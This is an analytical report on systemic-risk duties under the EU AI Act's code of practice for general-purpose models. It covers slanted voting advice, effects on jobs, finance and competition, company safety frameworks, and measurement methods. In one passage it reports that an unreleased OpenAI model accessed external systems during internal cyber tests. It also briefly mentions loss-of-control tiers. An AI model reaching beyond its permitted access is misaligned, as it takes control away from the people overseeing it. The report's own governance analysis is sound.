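> Users reported that our current assistant favours two parties when it gives voting advice. We tested the new model with 1,200 invented voters in a country with six parties, each of which had the best-matching published programme for 200 voters. The model recommended one of the same two parties to 720 voters, although only 400 matched them best, so at least 320 received a poorer match. Tests in three other member states showed similar patterns. Our previous model had the same slant, but in a small trial one participant in ten followed the new model's advice, compared with one in twenty for the old model. If 600,000 people ask for advice before the election, the slant could redirect about 16,000 votes, compared with 8,000 for the old model at the same level of use. We are unsure how well the trial predicts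 real voting. We have identified this as a systemic risk and rate it "moderate". We will release the model only if no two parties' combined share of recommendations exceeds their share of best matches by five percentage points or more, after allowing for sampling error. We changed the assistant so that it compares every party before recommending one. In a new test, which outside evaluators repeated, it recommended the two parties to 420 of the 1,200 voters, an excess of under two points. We will repeat the test monthly during the campaign and reconsider our decision if requests for voting advice exceed one million.

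The estimate of 16,000 votes comes from the 320 poorer matches among 1,200 voters, or about 27%. The same share of 600,000 people is 160,000, and one in ten of them follows the advice. After the correction, the same calculation gives about 1,000 votes.

The best defence of the short entry starts from the essential characteristics. If a risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, the Code requires no further analysis of it, and a purposive reading can't change that. The European Commission confirms in its questions and answers, updated in July 2026, that the Code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. The recitals also make the level of detail proportionate to the risk. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) presents the difficulty as managing risk effectively without compromising innovation. A company that had to run a trial for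 every example in Appendix 1.1 would need more than a dozen research programmes for each release.

That defence fails because the company skipped a required step. Measure 2.1 requires it to analyse a risk's relevant characteristics before deciding whether the risk is systemic. The company relied on the fact that weaker models can give similar advice, without examining whether voters follow the new model more often. It also ignored the complaints, which it had to take into account, and the number of users, which the Code lists as a source of risk. Under the chapter's first recital, state-of-the-art methods will often be necessary unless a simpler one can "conclusively" rule the risk out, which the company's two-sentence argument doesn't do.

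The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a different part of the Code, on who inside a company manages risk, but its method of interpretation is useful here. The method is based on wording, context and purpose, and also takes account of proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have practical effect. If the short entry were enough, any company could paste it into any report, and the search for unlisted risks would have almost no practical effect.

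The text therefore requires the first part of the thorough entry, up to a reasoned comparison between the new model and weaker ones. This doesn't necessarily require a trial, since published research or a small test might be enough. The company must complete the rest of the entry only if it finds that the risk is systemic. On the intermediate reading of "specific to", the doubled effect in the trial is a strong reason for that finding.

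If voters had followed both models equally often, and the company had compared the models at equal use, it could probably have stopped after the comparison. It could then have released the assistant under the Code without correcting its slant, which might still redirect 16,000 votes.

A company that leaves out a risk, such as one to elections, would still have to explain that decision to the AI Office. Measure 7.3 expressly requires a description of how the company searched for risks, but not a reason for each one it left out. However, it also requires "any information relevant to understanding" the results, which includes the reason elections are missing from them. METR takes this approach in its template, where a company records the risks it considered and why it included or excluded them.

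The public might never see that explanation. Signatories publish a summary of a Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the summary needs only a high-level description of the results.

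## Are effects on jobs, competition and financial markets part of the duty?

Economic harm can be part of the duty, because a systemic risk must affect the Union market and the Code lists economic security among its examples for signatories' own search for risks. The case is strongest for financial disruption, which one widely used model could cause. It is much weaker for jobs, because the evidence is about AI as a whole rather than any single model. For competition, it depends on whether the harm comes from the model's behaviour or from the company's commercial success.

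### What "the Union market" adds

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must affect the EU market, but the article's list of protected interests doesn't mention the economy. A company could infer that the effect on the market is only a measure of scale. On that reading, a model that put half of Europe's travel agents out of business would pose no systemic risk unless it also damaged one of the listed interests.

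That inference goes too far. Under the definition, the impact on the market can also come from the models' reach, and a widely used product most obviously affects the economy. Mass unemployment or a banking crisis would harm society as a whole in any case. But the Act defines risk in terms of harm, and not every economic loss is a harm in this sense. For example, losing customers to a better product is an ordinary result of competition.

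Economic harm can meet the "Union market" condition whether or not the term has a strictly commercial meaning, so the dispute over that meaning matters less here than it does for elections. Hacker and colleagues trace the commercial reading to the Act's origins in product safety and to Article 114 of the EU's treaty, which gives the EU power to harmonise the internal market. Their own, broader reading still includes commercial interests.

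Recital 110 also mentions "public and economic security", disruption of critical sectors, and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire domain activity". Disruption of financial markets fits all three. The Act doesn't define economic security, but in EU policy the term usually refers to supply chains, critical infrastructure and dependence on foreign suppliers. It therefore fits reliance on a few AI companies better than a fall in junior hiring.

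The Code's other relevant example is concentration of power, which is also an unlisted risk. The Code gives little help with analysing either risk. Measure 3.1 suggests "market analyses", but these are about what rival models can do, and the forecasts it suggests are about matters such as computing power and energy use.

### Jobs

The most detailed recent evidence comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

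Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This was mostly because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, which the French central bank published in October 2026, reports a similar pattern in France. By March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That article puts the shortfall at about 75,000 hires a year. Fewer permanent contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively didn't differ significantly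 from employment elsewhere.

Researchers dispute how much of this gap AI has caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected AI as the explanation for the 16% decline reported in an earlier version of the American study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their own results descriptive, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. AI is therefore a plausible cause of at least part of the gap.

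Evidence of a wider effect in Europe is thin. Economists at the European Central Bank had found only minor effects on employment by March 2026, according to AFP's *AI not hitting European jobs for now* (2026). The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) calls the net effect uncertain. But the Act also covers effects that are only reasonably foreseeable, and in a 2026 survey of some 7,000 French firms, analysed by Genre and Parpais, firms expected AI to have a moderately negative impact on employment over the next three years.

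Even if AI caused the whole decline in hiring, these studies couldn't show which model was responsible. The American researchers measure exposure mainly by how far language models could automate an occupation's tasks. Those ratings are based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the French researchers also use a language model to rate tasks. A translator gets the same score whether the employer uses Gemini, Claude or no AI at all. To distinguish replacement from assistance, the American researchers use records of what people ask Claude, but they treat these as a guide to AI use in general and don't estimate how many jobs Claude affected.

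Those records show that a provider could classify the uses of its own model in the same way and check whether the share that replaces human work rises with each release. Effects on jobs also fit the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" better than political slant does, because a more capable model can take over more of a person's work.

Mitigation is the harder problem. A model threatens a junior translator's job by translating well, so its provider could reduce the risk only by making the model less useful. The Code encourages safeguards that remove a danger while keeping a model's benefits, but it is hard to imagine such a safeguard here. Providers also don't decide how many people employers hire.

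On present evidence, a signatory should probably put large-scale job loss on its initial list of risks and examine how people use its model, but requiring much more would be difficult. EU employment law doesn't make up for this, because the duty to consult workers' representatives before collective redundancies doesn't apply when a firm only stops recruiting graduates.

### Financial markets

The term "systemic risk" was used in finance long before it appeared in AI law. Hacker and colleagues recount that the 2010 regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board defined it as a risk of disruption in the financial system with potentially serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy. The Board monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, which often come from the connections between institutions. For example, a hundred banks may each look sound and still fail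 together because they all hold the same asset.

The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of advanced models. Its definition in Article 3(65) might therefore not cover a case where every bank relied on the same mediocre model, even though a financial regulator would recognise that as a systemic risk.

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Board's scientific committee, identifies "model uniformity" as one of the main ways AI could make finance less stable. Suppose that sixty investment funds use the same model to interpret the news. A central bank makes an ambiguous announcement, and the model interprets it as bad for property companies. Each fund receives sensible advice to sell some of its property shares. Because they all sell at once, the price falls much further than the news justifies, and funds that invested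 borrowed money must sell even more to repay their lenders. If each fund had relied on a different analyst, some would probably have bought shares instead.

Lending can become uniform in the same way. If most banks judge borrowers with one model, a business that one bank refuses will probably be refused by the others, and an error about a particular industry could cut off its credit everywhere. Discovering a flaw in the model could also be dangerous, because people tend to abandon an algorithm quickly once they have seen it make mistakes. Many institutions might then withdraw at the same moment from positions they had taken on its advice. Ordinary savers could also withdraw their deposits at the same moment if a popular assistant gave a million of them the same cautious advice about a bank in the news.

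This mechanism is plausible but not new. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that financial firms already learn from the same textbooks, and that four suppliers have more than half the market for financial risk management systems. They acknowledge that some researchers expect AI to make markets more efficient because it processes information better than people do, but reply that this argument assumes perfect markets.

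Nobody yet knows how large the effect is. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that few respondents collected data on AI-related market correlations. Financial firms seemed to make little use of generative AI in critical functions at that time. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that overall AI adoption in finance appears to have accelerated since the FSB's 2024 report on the subject, though banks remain more cautious about core financial decisions.

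It would be easier to require a provider to assess this financial risk than the risk to jobs. Few people dispute that a financial crisis is harmful, and a single popular model could make firms behave alike even if no other model contributed. The provider also knows which financial firms buy access from it directly, whereas a bank usually can't tell which model its competitors use. The provider could test whether differently worded requests from different firms lead to nearly the same advice.

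If firms hand decisions to a new model because it is so much better than the old one, its capability explains why they all depend on it. That would answer the provider's best objection, which is that the risk of everyone selling at once isn't specific to high-impact capabilities because a weak model could also cause it.

Financial law covers only part of the problem. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, EU supervisors oversee the technology suppliers they designate as critical to finance. They mainly check whether a service is secure and keeps working, so a model that never failed but gave every customer the same advice could pass.

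Cecchetti and colleagues note that the authorities responsible for the stability of the whole financial system can't regulate AI providers, because the providers aren't financial institutions. The authorities can still act on banks, for instance through capital requirements, and Cecchetti and colleagues think such tools would be broadly sufficient with some adjustments. The FSB's twelve proposed practices, including one on dependence on outside suppliers, are also for financial institutions. A bank could follow all twelve without learning how many other banks rely on the same model.

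### Competition

Cecchetti and colleagues write that thousands of companies use AI from very few providers. They attribute this to the enormous cost of developing the underlying models, and add that switching providers may also be expensive for customers. The FSB observes that some global technology companies now supply both the models and the computing infrastructure they run on.

Each customer may have good reasons to choose the leading supplier, but together their choices create a single point of failure. Cecchetti and colleagues compare this with the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled millions of Windows computers. If hospitals, banks and ministries all depended on one model, a bad update could interrupt their work at the same time. One could reasonably expect the model's provider to assess that risk, since recital 110 mentions disruption of critical sectors and the provider decides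 when and how to release updates.

Market power fits the duty less well, because it comes from investment, contracts and customers' habits as well as from what a model can do. EU competition law allows a company to become dominant but prohibits it from abusing that position, so it would be odd if Article 55 obliged a provider to treat its own success as a risk and reduce it. But the Code's phrase "concentration of power" can also have a wider meaning. If a company could use a model far ahead of all others to take control of other industries, the risk would come directly from the model's capabilities.

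Assistants can also affect competition by steering what people buy. Suppose an assistant helps Europeans choose five million hotel stays a year and slightly favours large chains, because its training data contained more reviews of them. If this changes 2% of bookings, independent hotels lose 100,000 stays a year, even though every recommendation was for a decent hotel. An AI agent that made the booking itself could have a larger effect, because the customer might never see the alternatives.

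This is the commercial version of the slanted political assistant, and a provider can investigate it in much the same way, by asking for thousands of recommendations and looking for a pattern. But losses to one trade would rarely be large enough to count as harm to society as a whole. The steering would probably have to affect many kinds of purchase, or determine which firms survive in an important industry.

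The Digital Markets Act prohibits large platform companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" from ranking their own products above competitors' similar products. Its definition of ranking includes recommendations by virtual assistants. But an assistant's provider may not be a gatekeeper, and an accidental preference for unrelated hotel chains doesn't favour the provider's own products. EU consumer law requires companies to disclose paid placement in search results, but nobody has paid for this preference. Even where these rules apply, a signatory has to consider such steering when it searches for risks.

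### One model's share of a collective effect

A signatory has to identify the systemic risks "stemming from the model", but many economic effects come from several models together. Suppose share prices collapse if funds that follow AI advice sell €10 billion of shares in a day. One day, five models from different providers each lead funds to sell €3 billion, or €15 billion in total. No model could have caused the crash alone, and none was necessary, because the other four would still have led to €12 billion of sales. All five providers could truthfully report both facts, and if the AI Office accepted their reports, nobody would have assessed the crash.

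Providers have a serious legal argument that the duty does not cover the collective effects of several models. Article 55 makes each provider responsible for its own model, and none can see or control how its rivals' customers behave. Hacker and colleagues distinguish risks from one model from risks that arise when several fail together. They argue that defining systemic risk by the capabilities of single models contradicts decades of research on how such risk arises in finance. A court could accept that criticism and still conclude that the legislators had left collective effects to other authorities.

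However, a provider can assess what its own model adds to the conditions into which it is released. A factory that seeks a permit to discharge waste into a river can't ignore the waste already there. Similarly, each provider in the example could report that its model adds €3 billion of sales to a market in which other models may already be causing €12 billion. The Code supports this approach by listing interactions with other AI models among the sources of systemic risk. A very popular model may account for most of the effect by itself. Cecchetti and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT has more than 60% of subscriptions to generative AI systems.

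To make such an assessment, a provider needs to know something about its competitors. It can often test their models by buying access, but it can't find out who their customers are or how those customers use the advice. Under the Code's principle of cooperation, signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and accept that cooperation may involve agreements to exchange information. Five providers could therefore give their models the same hundred news reports and compare the advice.

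But the principle is only a recital, so it doesn't oblige anyone to run a joint assessment. Under the principle, any cooperation must also comply with EU law, and competition law limits what rivals may tell each other about their customers and plans. An independent body could avoid this problem by collecting the figures in confidence and giving each provider only the totals.

A provider can also reduce its own contribution without waiting for other providers. For example, it could release updates to financial firms in stages, so that a new flaw wouldn't affect all of them on the same day.

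## What have companies assessed so far?

The thresholds companies have published for their most capable models mainly concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, and five months later Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Companies also study political bias, emotional reliance and effects on work, but mostly as research, without stating what result would stop a release.

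Outsiders can see only part of what a signatory does. It sends its full safety framework and Model Reports to the AI Office, and has to publish summaries only in limited circumstances. Companies also publish system cards, or model cards, which describe a new model's abilities and test results. A risk missing from these public documents may still appear in a confidential Model Report, either with a full analysis or with a reason for dismissing it, so its absence doesn't show that the company failed to assess it.

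An earlier comparison, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, matched excerpts from more than a dozen companies' frameworks and model cards to the safety measures in the Code's third draft. Because it predates the final Code, it covers what companies had promised voluntarily, not what they have done under the Code.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI had a release threshold for persuasion before the Code existed. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it rated each model's persuasiveness as low, medium, high or critical, and it promised to release only models that rated medium or lower after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o medium in 2024. The scale compared a model's writing with human writing on the same topic, so it measured how convincing a model could be, not how its ordinary answers affected a population.

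Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI formally tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

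A mild political slant in an assistant's answers would fail this test. Even if it changed an election result, that would not by itself cause deaths, and the harm has no obvious dollar value. Slanted newspapers influenced voters long before frontier AI, so the risk is new only if the scale or low cost of an assistant's influence makes it new. The requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy excludes most slow effects, although it is hard to see how a company would remedy a changed election result. Job losses could exceed the dollar threshold but would build up over years.

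OpenAI gave two reasons for the removal: persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, and many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The second reason doesn't apply under the AI Act, whose definition of systemic risk includes effects on society as a whole.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion in other ways, by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating misuse such as influence operations, and relying on its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. The restrictions and investigations target people who misuse the product. The Model Spec is more relevant to accidental slant because it applies to every conversation, but it sets no limit on how far a model's measured behaviour may depart from the intended behaviour.

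Fortune (2025) reported that specialists were divided over the decision to remove persuasion. Some critics objected, while one researcher defended the removal, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release. That defence was reasonable in April 2025, but Hackenburg and colleagues have since shown that large trials can measure persuasiveness. The harder problem now is working out what such a result means for real voters.

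### OpenAI's framework for the Code

The subject returned with the Code, which requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the company's safety framework under the Code and also serves as its framework under a Californian law on catastrophic AI risks. In its announcement, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and presented the new document as addressing specific legal obligations.

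OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident". Slanted answers in millions of conversations are not a single incident, but they could still fall under the definition, because the figures are only examples and OpenAI states that it uses "systemic" to cover the risks in the AI Act as well as those in the Californian law. OpenAI's list of risk categories is narrower, containing only the Code's four compulsory risks.

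OpenAI's summary describes a "holistic" process for finding risks, which draws on sources including internal research, outside experts and the European Commission. But it doesn't name any risk outside the four listed categories, even to dismiss it. OpenAI may have explained what the process found to the AI Office in a Model Report.

OpenAI describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, though most of the loss-of-control tiers are provisional. The top cyber tier, for example, includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of these three risks. It describes no tiers for harmful manipulation, calls its approach to that risk "exploratory", and is still in the early stages of developing a way to assess it.

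If the full framework is the same, it falls short of the Code, which requires measurable tiers for each compulsory risk. Such tiers are hard to define for manipulation, though. METR's template gives sample tiers for the other three risks but only a placeholder for manipulation. A model reaches the cyber tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours, but manipulation has no equally convenient unit.

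OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release. This makes sense for an influence campaign, which can leave traces such as many accounts pushing the same message. An accidental slant in the model's answers leaves no such traces, because the users are ordinary people asking innocent questions. To find it, OpenAI would have to look for a pattern in the answers.

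OpenAI also defines manipulation somewhat more narrowly than the Code does. It refers to the strategic distortion of human behaviour, while the Code refers to "behaviour or beliefs". Leaving out beliefs may not matter much, because OpenAI also mentions the manipulation of public opinion. But all of its examples (influence operations, election interference and "other coordinated campaigns") have an organiser.

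A difference in the rules for updating Model Reports could matter more for slow effects. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and it considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. The November 2025 version of METR's template has a stricter exemption, which also requires the model's propensities and affordances to be unchanged. Suppose ten times as many people start asking an assistant for voting advice while the model behind it stays the same. Under OpenAI's wording, the company could skip the six-monthly update. The change would then lead to an update only through OpenAI's separate commitment to update a report when a model's use materially increases risk.

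### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI formally rates recent models using the categories in its Preparedness Framework. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI treated all three models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and found that none had reached that level in self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). These ratings do not cover manipulation, though OpenAI may have tested for it separately.

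Cyber capability also led OpenAI to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the rewrite came after Astra approached the critical threshold, and that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests, and that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one type of training while it strengthened its safeguards. The company was evidently willing to make large sacrifices to address a risk that it could measure and had seen occur.

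OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, is organised around three stages: containing models during research, testing their alignment during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. An assistant that gives mildly slanted answers to honest questions doesn't fit easily into any of them, because nobody is misusing it and it counts as misaligned only if the company has decided what even-handed answers look like.

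OpenAI's July statement on the Code, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), has a similar emphasis. Published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, it uses cybersecurity as its example of governance in practice and mentions neither manipulation nor effects that build up over many uses. It also describes OpenAI's work on labels and watermarks for AI-generated content, which a separate code of practice covers. Although a label can warn a voter that a video of a candidate is synthetic, it can't reveal a slant in an assistant that the voter already knows is AI.

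### Google's manipulation threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to manipulate others, substantially changing their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this would be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale".

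A company can test a model against such a threshold before release, which brings Google closer than OpenAI to what the Code requires for manipulation. But the threshold concerns misuse and severe harm, so an accidental slant in everyday answers would probably fall outside it, and probably outside the Code's definition too.

Google has since applied the manipulation threshold, concluding in its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model had not reached it. Its researchers have also kept working on the tests, most visibly in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues. Google DeepMind describes the threshold as a way to put its earlier manipulation research into practice. This is the clearest public example of research on human influence informing release decisions. A company could do the same with research on political bias if it decided in advance how much bias was too much.

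### Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for models that can do AI research by themselves. It acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models in a footnote, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it judged that the capability was not yet understood well enough. Its separate framework for California's law, published in December 2025, covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

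Because the Code emphasizes precaution, poor understanding of a risk is a weak reason for a signatory not to assess it, though it is a sensible reason not to invent a precise threshold. Anthropic has signed the whole Code, so it must assess manipulation regardless of what its own policy covers.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 covers malicious use, chiefly weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control. Some of its thresholds are test scores. For example, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a test of honesty. In the model card for Grok 4, published the same month, xAI also reported results for political bias and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. It therefore measured something close to the slant in this report's examples and published the result beside its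 safety tests. But the framework set no limit for political bias, so no score would have blocked the release.

Meta, which has not signed the Code, limited its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 to cybersecurity and to chemical and biological weapons. Its criteria require harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, as do OpenAI's five criteria, which OpenAI acknowledges were partly inspired by Meta's. This requirement makes it harder for slow effects to qualify under either framework. Neither Article 55 nor the Act's definition of systemic risk contains such a requirement, so Meta couldn't rely on it to leave out a risk that otherwise meets the definition.

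Mistral has signed the whole Code, but it was not among the 12 companies whose published safety policies METR compared in December 2025. Its absence from that comparison is not evidence of what Mistral has sent to the AI Office.

The table shows the position in each company's document at the date given. Some of the companies have revised theirs since.

| Company and document | Risks with thresholds or tiers | Manipulation or persuasion | Unlisted risks to society |
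|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Listed, but without tiers | None named |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, manipulation | Has a threshold | No threshold |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) | Weapons, AI research | Left out as not sufficiently understood | No threshold |
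| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | No threshold | Political bias measured in a model card, but no threshold |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | No threshold | Criteria exclude most slow effects |
| Mistral | None in METR's December 2025 comparison | None in the same comparison | None in the same comparison |

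### Research that doesn't decide a release

Companies know more about their models' effects on society than is apparent from their thresholds. OpenAI has studied ChatGPT's effects on emotional wellbeing, and in October 2025 it published a method for measuring political bias. Anthropic tests whether Claude treats opposing political views even-handedly and publishes data on how people use Claude at work.

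Unlike a risk assessment, such research doesn't commit a company to act on a bad result. Under the Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI can't release it until its safeguards are sufficient. If a study found that a new model was twice as slanted as the old one, nothing in that framework would delay the release. OpenAI might well correct the model anyway, out of concern for its users or its reputation, but the public can't know how large a slant the company would tolerate.

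Some tests fall between the two. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported mental health evaluations and, for the first time, tests designed specifically for users under 18, alongside its Preparedness ratings. It ran safety evaluations at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because these account for the vast majority of use, and capability tests at the highest. The lowest settings are also the right ones for studying aggregate effects, which depend on the answers most people receive. OpenAI could test political slant at these settings too.

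This research also affects a signatory's legal position. If a company's own researchers have found a political slant in its model, it can't cite a lack of evidence as a reason to leave political bias off its initial list of risks. It could still conclude that the slant isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, but its reasons would have to be consistent with its own results. A company that has never looked for a slant has less to explain, at least until an outsider publishes a study of its model or a similar one.

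## How could a company measure what its model does to a whole population?

A company can find out fairly cheaply whether its model's answers favor one side and how many people receive them. With some tens of thousands of volunteers, it can also estimate how much those answers change opinions. An effect on turnout or an election result is much harder to detect, because a politically important change can be too small to show up in any feasible study. The company therefore has to estimate the effect by measuring each step that leads to it and multiplying the results.

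### Why single conversations reveal so little

An assistant's answer to a political question might move each user's opinion slightly away from where an even-handed answer would have left it. Some of this error comes from chance or from the wording of a question, so it differs between users and largely cancels out across a population. The error that comes from the model itself doesn't cancel out, because everyone who uses the model shares it.

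The correlation r expresses how much of the error people share. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if their errors are identical. If n people's errors each have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of s, the variance of their average error, which is the square of its standard deviation, is:

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The variance of an average over n people is the sum of their n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances between them, divided by n². If each variance is s² and each covariance is rs², this equals s²(r + (1 − r)/n). As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r stays the same.

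Let s be the standard deviation of each person's error. If a million people's errors are independent, their average error has a standard deviation of 0.001s. If the correlation between any two people's errors is r = 0.1, it is about 0.32s, more than 300 times as large. Averaging over a million people with correlated errors like these removes no more error than averaging over ten people with independent errors.

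A tester can't see this difference by reading one answer. At r = 0.1, the shared part accounts for only a tenth of the variance in each person's error, so it is hard to tell apart from the rest. The tester has to average over many answers to find it. With 1,000 varied questions, the unshared part of the average shrinks to about 0.03s, and a shared slant of 0.32s stands out. Röttger and colleagues accordingly argue that detecting risks from wide use requires different methods from detecting dangerous capabilities.

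A company can detect a slant in its model's writing by averaging the model's answers. To estimate the effect on a population, it would also need to know how many people use the model, how much of the slant they absorb, and what they would have read instead.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Once it exists, a company can run it at little cost on every new version of a model before release. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another study published by the Joint Research Centre, cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations on subjects including demographic bias and sycophancy. Many of these evaluations cover only a narrow aspect of their subject, and many contain questions written by models, which can be unreliable.

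Benchmarks for manipulation are at an early stage. In one of Vanschoren's examples, an AI tries to talk another AI into transferring money, so no human is involved. Companies can also train a model to do well on a public benchmark without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Vanschoren recommends safeguards against this and suggests that the authorities update benchmarks every six months.

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, grade 18 models on the Code's four compulsory risks, using 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks. They reword each question and place it in an invented work situation, so that a model is less likely to succeed by remembering the original. In their overview, grades for harmful manipulation run from C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI to D for Meta and Mistral. Manipulation was the weakest of the four categories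 for seven of the nine providers.

These grades are weak evidence of political slant. One of the questions is a request for coordinated propaganda that deepens social divisions, and a model does well by refusing. It could refuse every such request and still favour one party whenever it was asked about taxes.

The dashboard can score a model by its average or its worst result on each question, and scores are 14 to 37 points lower when it uses the worst. The average is more relevant to an aggregate effect, but it doesn't show which way a model's answers lean.

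Users of the dashboard can also adjust a model's safety score for its capability. The result is s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w, where s is now the safety score, c the capability score and w the weight given to capability. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets about 57 when w is one half. The formula leaves out how many people use the model, so two equally capable models with the same safety score get the same result even if one has a thousand times as many users.

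Emmerson and colleagues state that the dashboard is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance. In their own checks, a human reviewer judged that only 8 of 16 reworded manipulation questions still tested the original harm. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, only 10 said they understood what a score does not represent.

### Testing the answers voters get

Outsiders can put realistic questions to an assistant without the company's help. The best European example is a test of voting advice that the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ran before the October 2025 election and reported in a press release, *AP warns* (2025). As Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe in *Fact check* (2025), the authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and compared the chatbots' advice with the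 results of two established online voting tools.

The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Some other parties almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) compares the 56% with the two parties' poll shares of 20% and 16%. That comparison understates the error, because the test used the same number of invented voter profiles for each party. With 15 parties in parliament, a chatbot that matched every profile correctly would have chosen those two in about 13% of cases. But real users don't divide equally among parties, so to estimate how many votes the advice could redirect, a company would have to weight the profiles to resemble the people who ask for it.

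The Dutch result also shows that an average on a left–right scale could miss a model's slant. One of the favoured parties is on the right and the other on the left, so the average might be close to neutral even though other parties, including several near the centre, lost recommendations. A company therefore has to compare results party by party.

The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish analysis in which popular chatbots also favoured certain parties. A Dutch ministry memo, Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), records that the data protection authority's first test led the ministry to open talks with the large chatbot providers, and that the authority has since run another test. In the later test, on municipal elections, chatbots often ignored local parties,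 according to *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a post on the company blog of Beeble.

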